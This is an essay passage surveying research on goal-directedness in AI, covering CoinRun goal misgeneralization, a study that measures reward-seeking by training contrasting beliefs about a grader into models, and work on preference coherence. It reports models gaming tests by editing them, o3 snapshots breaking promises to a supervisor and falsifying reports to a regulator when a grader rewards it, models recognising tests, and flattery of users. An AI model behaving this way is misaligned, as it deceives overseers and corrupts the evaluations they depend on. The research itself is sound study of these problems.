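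The effect of practice has been surprisingly hard to show in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one until they were sick of it. Volunteers who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to produce habits by long training, using several tasks. All five failed, as people with a lot of practice adjusted to a change in the outcome's value about as well as people with little.

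These failures don't show that people have no habits. A few days in a laboratory may be too little practice, and being told to eat a whole bowl of crisps may prompt volunteers to think before they next respond. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found in 2019 that people who had practised a set of responses for days, and then had to learn new ones, fell back on the old responses when they had to answer very fast. When they had a little more time, deliberation usually overrode the habit and they answered correctly. Experiments that give people time to think may therefore miss what they would do in a hurry.

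### Moving the coin

AI researchers had the same difficulty with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to do more of whatever has earned reward. The agents received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

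The agents became good at getting the coin in training, where it was always at the end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, agents often ran past it to the end. Because the two had always been in the same place during training, a perfect record there could not show which one an agent had learned to pursue. In Russell's terms, the agents had done well on the performance measure without acquiring the goal it stood for.

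Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also remedied the failure by training an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, after which it could find coins anywhere in the level.

Counting successes can mislead an observer even after the coin has moved. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, because a character running to the right often bumps into a coin on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a weak interest in coins. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison between the real coin and an invisible one. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed the invisible one,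 so the real coin may have attracted them slightly.

This experiment separates one possible goal from another, but it is less informative about whether the agent had a goal at all, because a goal of reaching the end of the level and a habit of pressing right would produce much the same behaviour. Outcome devaluation would help, but it is not obvious how to make the end of a level worthless to an agent that has finished learning. A rat can learn at a meal that a food is bad and use that knowledge at the lever an hour later. The CoinRun agent can learn about an outcome only through further training in the game, which would also change its habits.

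### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models can learn facts from documents and act on them elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this ability to test what models have learned to pursue. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores each answer. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The model's behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

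The simplest experiment would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But capable models often recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was shown a conflict between a grader and users, it concluded that it was being tested and wrote the code that users wanted.

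They therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Their longer account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the procedure:

1. Choose a harmless matter of style, such as whether a program builds a list in one compact line (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on about 9,200 documents, half describing a grader that rewards comprehensions and half describing users who prefer loops.
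3. Train a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they write comprehensions.

The measure is the gap

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the rate at which a copy's programs have the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds instead of the raw rate, since a model that already writes comprehensions 98 per cent of the time has little room to write more.

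The documents describe only what each party likes and never show a model obeying anyone, so the copies can't simply imitate what they read. Both copies read equally often about graders, users, loops and comprehensions, and their documents differ only in who likes loops and who likes comprehensions. Adams and Dickinson balanced their experiment in much the same way, by making all their rats ill and varying which food the illness followed.

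The experiment includes a second party because of an early failure. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that European law favoured comprehensions. The model started writing comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership must want to obey the law. A model that learns only what the grader likes could similarly conclude that users must like it.

To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and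 Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests used to score their programs. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They therefore differ from the o3 released to the public. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshots to the late ones when averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, though the growth was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another.

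Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of programming style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

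| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the two copies shows that the late model's honesty depended on its beliefs about what would score well. With the 9 per cent figure alone, the model would probably have seemed fairly honest. A second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

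The early snapshot broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much discussion of honesty made honesty more salient to the model. If they had trained only one copy and compared it with the original, they would have mistaken the drop for an effect of the grader's preferences.

The experiment mainly tests the belief criterion. It shows that the late model's choices depend on what it believes the grader will reward, but it doesn't vary how much the model wants the reward. A model may want a high score for its own sake or because a low score would lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. A further experiment could separate these motives with an equivalent of the sickening pellet, perhaps by convincing a model that scores no longer affect its training and checking whether it still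 chooses what it believes the grader will reward.

The evidence about o3 also calls for caution because it comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on documents creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A null result in an unfamiliar model could therefore mean that the model is indifferent to its grader or that the training failed to instil the belief, the same problem as with the thirsty rats. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 blog post by vigji, reports trying the experiment on snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

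### When training favours reward-seeking

A theory of when reward-seeking spreads would help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

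Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among kinds of task. With ten kinds, the system has 1,000 attempts to learn a trick that works on only one of them. With 5,000 kinds, it has only two attempts to learn each such trick, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

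Varied training did fix the problem in CoinRun, because moving the coin around meant that the end of the level no longer predicted reward. Developers can break many accidental connections this way. But they can't break the connection between reward and the grader's approval, because in this kind of training that approval is the reward. Varied tasks therefore remove habits like running to the right, but they reward a model that pursues what its developers want and one that pursues a high score equally. The exception is when the grader makes mistakes, in which case the model that pursues a high score does better.

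## What the tests show about language models

Researchers have applied most of the criteria in the earlier sections to language models, and the results vary considerably by criterion. Language models can outperform the best specialised planning programs, but they can also change their answer when someone swaps the order of two options, and fail to use an ability they showed a moment earlier.

### Success on tasks

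The best models do very well by Russell's standard, which is performance on a stated measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, scores them by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and its update finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

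Models have also caught up at planning, which for years was a standard example of something they couldn't do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks and checked every solution with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialised planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the tasks with meaningless ones, the models did worse, although Gemini still competed with the best planners. The models were evidently relying in part on familiar words, whose meanings conventional planners ignore. People would probably do worse with meaningless words too.

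Models do less well when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

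Under Russell's definition, an agent can be rational by one measure and not by another. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, which are also the easiest tasks to test. Success on them probably overstates how well models do in general.

### Consistency of choice

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the revealed-preference test that economists use on shoppers. They had it divide 25 budgets in each of four areas: risky investments, money now or later, sharing with another person, and food. They scored its choices with Afriat's index, which measures how far we would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. A consistent shopper scores 1, while the shopper who bought three As and then three Bs would score 0.5, because the rejected basket cost half of what the shopper spent each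 time.

GPT-3.5 scored close to 1 in all four areas, higher than a group of human participants, though a simple spending rule would have earned a perfect score. Its scores fell when the researchers described the prices in a less common way. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a much broader test on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

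P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, in fewer than 1 per cent of triples. A model that chose between each pair by tossing a coin would do so in 25 per cent. Larger models also followed expected utility theory more closely, valuing a gamble nearer to the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes.

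Two further tests examined more than consistency. The first used 20 small scenarios in which each starting point led to a good or bad outcome with some probability. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a starting point reflected where that point led. In the second, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities predict some answers outside the original test, although they failed to predict a large minority.

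Some of the inferred preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's, in which case its stated preferences would be quite different from those inferred from its choices.

### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, each outcome averages 50 per cent, and the fitted utilities treat the model as indifferent between them. Averaging is a sensible way to remove a bias unrelated to the outcomes, but the coherence is then in the averaged answers, and a single answer may still depend on the order.

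*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines single answers by giving 30 models choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, varying the scenario and the order and labels of the options. Changing the labels hardly affected most models' answers when the delay was clearly short or long. With delays of one to five years, where the choice is harder, several model families often reversed their answers when the two options swapped places. Across eight scenarios, some models' preference for the later reward shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

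We should expect reversals when choices are difficult. A person who is nearly indifferent between two flats may also be swayed by which one they saw first. Reversals are more worrying when a model seemed to have a strong preference. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking moral questions in several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranks countries differently depending on the setting it is working in, so GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate between lives may not hold in every setting.

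A model might have several preference rankings, with the wording of the prompt determining which one it uses. This would fit the finding stated in the title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). An observer could then predict the model well, but would need to know more than one ranking.

Even stable preferences might not guide what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes close to testing the desire criterion of Heyes and Dickinson. The researchers worked out how each model ranked outcomes, then gave it tasks with either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the consequence. Other models judged the work blind. The models didn't produce better work when the consequence was an outcome they ranked highly.

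This suggests that ranking an outcome highly is different from being motivated by it. But the models may not have believed the consequences were real. A person told that a good essay would end a famine might not write a better one either. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training beliefs about the grader into their models.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated when asked.

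### Are the errors systematic or scattered?

When a model makes mistakes, it could be consistently pursuing something other than what we asked for, or its behaviour could be too erratic to serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to separate these possibilities by asking a model the same question many times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

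Bias is the error in a language model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence.

Suppose two models each get 70 per cent on a test of ten yes-or-no questions. The first always gets the same three wrong, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second gets every question right 70 per cent of the time. If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average answer is 0.7. Its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its incoherence is 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.7.

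Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more thought, but this explains only part of the rise. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

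Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, as if the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

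Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements only partly support this. A model that always misses the same three questions may not know the answers, so bias isn't evidence of a goal. Variance isn't evidence against one either, since a burglar can try a different window every night with the same aim. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers accept that bias could dominate if developers trained a model on a badly chosen objective.

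All four models or families date from 2025. Variance tends to build up over a long task unless something corrects it, so newer models that can complete much longer tasks must be correcting many of their own errors. Hägele and colleagues corrected for variance by averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, and the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. Averaging is harder when an agent acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

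*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) calls models' failures systematic, meaning that they clustered around particular abilities, such as using tools, adapting a plan or applying common sense. In this sense, a model's failures could be systematic if they occurred mostly on tasks that need common sense, even if the model failed in a different way each time.

### Using abilities to the full

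A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it hasn't made full use of one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure only the second. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

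In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 per cent, or 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce that typical error to 0.2 centimetres.

Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough, when that is its only task, to build towers averaging 17 centimetres. If its towers average 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its estimates allow.

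The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block only once, although its output included a statement that it should probably take more measurements. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. On a task of building two towers of equal height despite interruptions, both scored very high for goal-directedness, although neither performed the task perfectly.

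Models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The score also roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

This approach deals with part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because the researchers set the goal and measure the skill separately. But they can't be sure the model is pursuing only that goal. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims quite well. The method also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Everitt and colleagues couldn't systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the results of their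 own actions instead of waiting for them. We can therefore infer little about more recent models from the scores.

### Comparing moves with an internal map

A model can also make bad moves because it is mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such mistakes inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through grid mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze described in the prompt. It did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

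When a maze had a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key and got through. In mazes with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The CoinRun agents similarly kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

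The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before it started reasoning. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within two steps of their true positions. The table compares the model's moves with the best moves in the real maze and in this decoded map. The last column shows how many of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been right.

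| Width of grid | Best move in real maze | Best move on decoded map | Mistakes the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded map explains 58 per cent of the mistakes. The researchers take this as evidence that many of them came from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, since the woman who drinks petrol because she thinks it is gin is also acting on a false belief. But the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every size. Some of the matches may also be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze.

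It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe found. We could test this in the robot whose memory cell held the number 7 by changing the number and seeing where the robot went. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in a single layer, its behaviour didn't change. It changed only when they altered every layer at once, at certain points in the text.

### Trained to predict text, judged as a reasoner

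Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use the term GenAI Evaluation Paradox for the mismatch between what developers train language models to do and what researchers judge them on. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, but researchers check whether its answers are true, consistent and free of bias.

The card puzzle shows how a psychologist's standard of rationality can conflict with the standard a model is trained to meet. If a model's training text contained the puzzle thousands of times, with answers in the proportions that Johnson-Laird and Wason found, the best predictor of that text would choose the A and the 2 in 46 per cent of cases and the correct A and 7 in only 4 per cent. A psychologist would call such a model irrational, but it would be doing as well as possible by the standard of its training.

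A model may fail a test because the test calls for something other than what the model learned to do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compare this to the distinction between competence and performance. They add that later training can also change how a model behaves. When developers train a model to get higher ratings from people, it may learn to flatter its users, even if that makes its answers less truthful.

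The paradox explains many of the human-like errors of early chatbots, but it is a weaker excuse for the errors of current models. Developers now also train models on many problems with checkable answers, so a test of correct reasoning measures something they were trained to do. Appealing to competence also carries the usual risk of excusing every error.

Tests can also make a model look more like an agent than it is. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied video recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and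 found that many of his apparent sentences repeated signs his teachers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in some studies of scheming: they readily credit the system with human traits, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence. Their recommendations include proper control conditions. This is good advice, and easier to follow with language models than with apes, because an experimenter can run the same model thousands of times, or train two copies that differ in a single belief, as Højmark and colleagues did. The comparison with ape research is a reason to distrust anecdotes about scheming, but it doesn't show that a controlled result is mistaken.

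### Do the norms of rationality apply?

An inconsistent answer counts as irrational only if the system ought to be consistent. A library, for example, is not irrational because two of its books disagree. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues conclude in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

Their reason is that these norms govern beliefs, and beliefs aim at truth. A model that has learned only to continue text will continue a flat-earther's blog as readily as an astronomer's, and it makes no mistake by doing both. But if further training has given the model the task of answering truthfully, it does make a mistake when it tells one user that the earth is flat and another that it is round.

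They also propose measuring how strongly a model believes something from the probabilities it gives to words that would express agreement or disagreement. In simplified form, if a model is asked whether Paris is in France and gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, its degree of belief is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. If the model is coherent, its degree of belief that Paris is not in France should be 0.1. An observer can check this without asking the model how confident it is. But when the probabilities change with the wording of the question, the observer has to decide which wording reveals the belief.

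Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this view, a chatbot's training doesn't determine what it wants. Evolution shaped people to have descendants, but many people don't want any. In the same way, training a model to predict text doesn't make that its goal.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a landlord about broken heating. If we assume that the chatbot wants to help, we can predict that it will ask when the heating broke, correct the spelling, and soften the tone if the user finds the letter too harsh. This interpretation groups together many different replies, so it meets Bennett's unity condition better than any simple rule about words would. We can predict very little by assuming that the chatbot wants to produce likely text, because almost any reply is likely in some context.

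If, as Stich objected to Dennett, we find others easy to interpret because they resemble us, then a system trained on human writing will be easy to interpret whether or not it is rational. We therefore need to test the interpretation in unfamiliar situations. Models that reversed their choices when two options swapped places did badly on such a test, while models whose responses barely changed across eight scenarios did well.

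### Which thing is the agent?

"ChatGPT" could refer to the trained model, to the character that appears in a conversation, or to the model together with the software around it. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the difference between the first two with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The model had never chosen an object, even though the character said it had thought of one. Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, and of the underlying model as able to play many roles.

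This matters for tests of coherence. Suppose that a model can play three characters who rank three outcomes as follows:

- The accountant prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The nurse prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The novelist prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Each of the three characters has consistent preferences. But if we pool their answers, two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the model as a whole appears to have circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found few such cycles, perhaps because their questions nearly always brought out the same character. Testing only that character may reveal little about the others.

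Companies that sell agents usually use the word "agent" to mean the model together with its tools. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no accepted definition and point out that even leading developers emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition is about results, since it requires the system to accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf. Anthropic's is partly about how the system works, since it requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed program that called a model at each step and always finished the job could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

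Adding tools can change which goals a system can pursue. A model that retains nothing between sessions can still work on a project for weeks if it keeps notes in a file and reads them at the start of each session. If someone rewrites the notes between sessions, the system may then pursue a different goal, even though the model itself has not changed.
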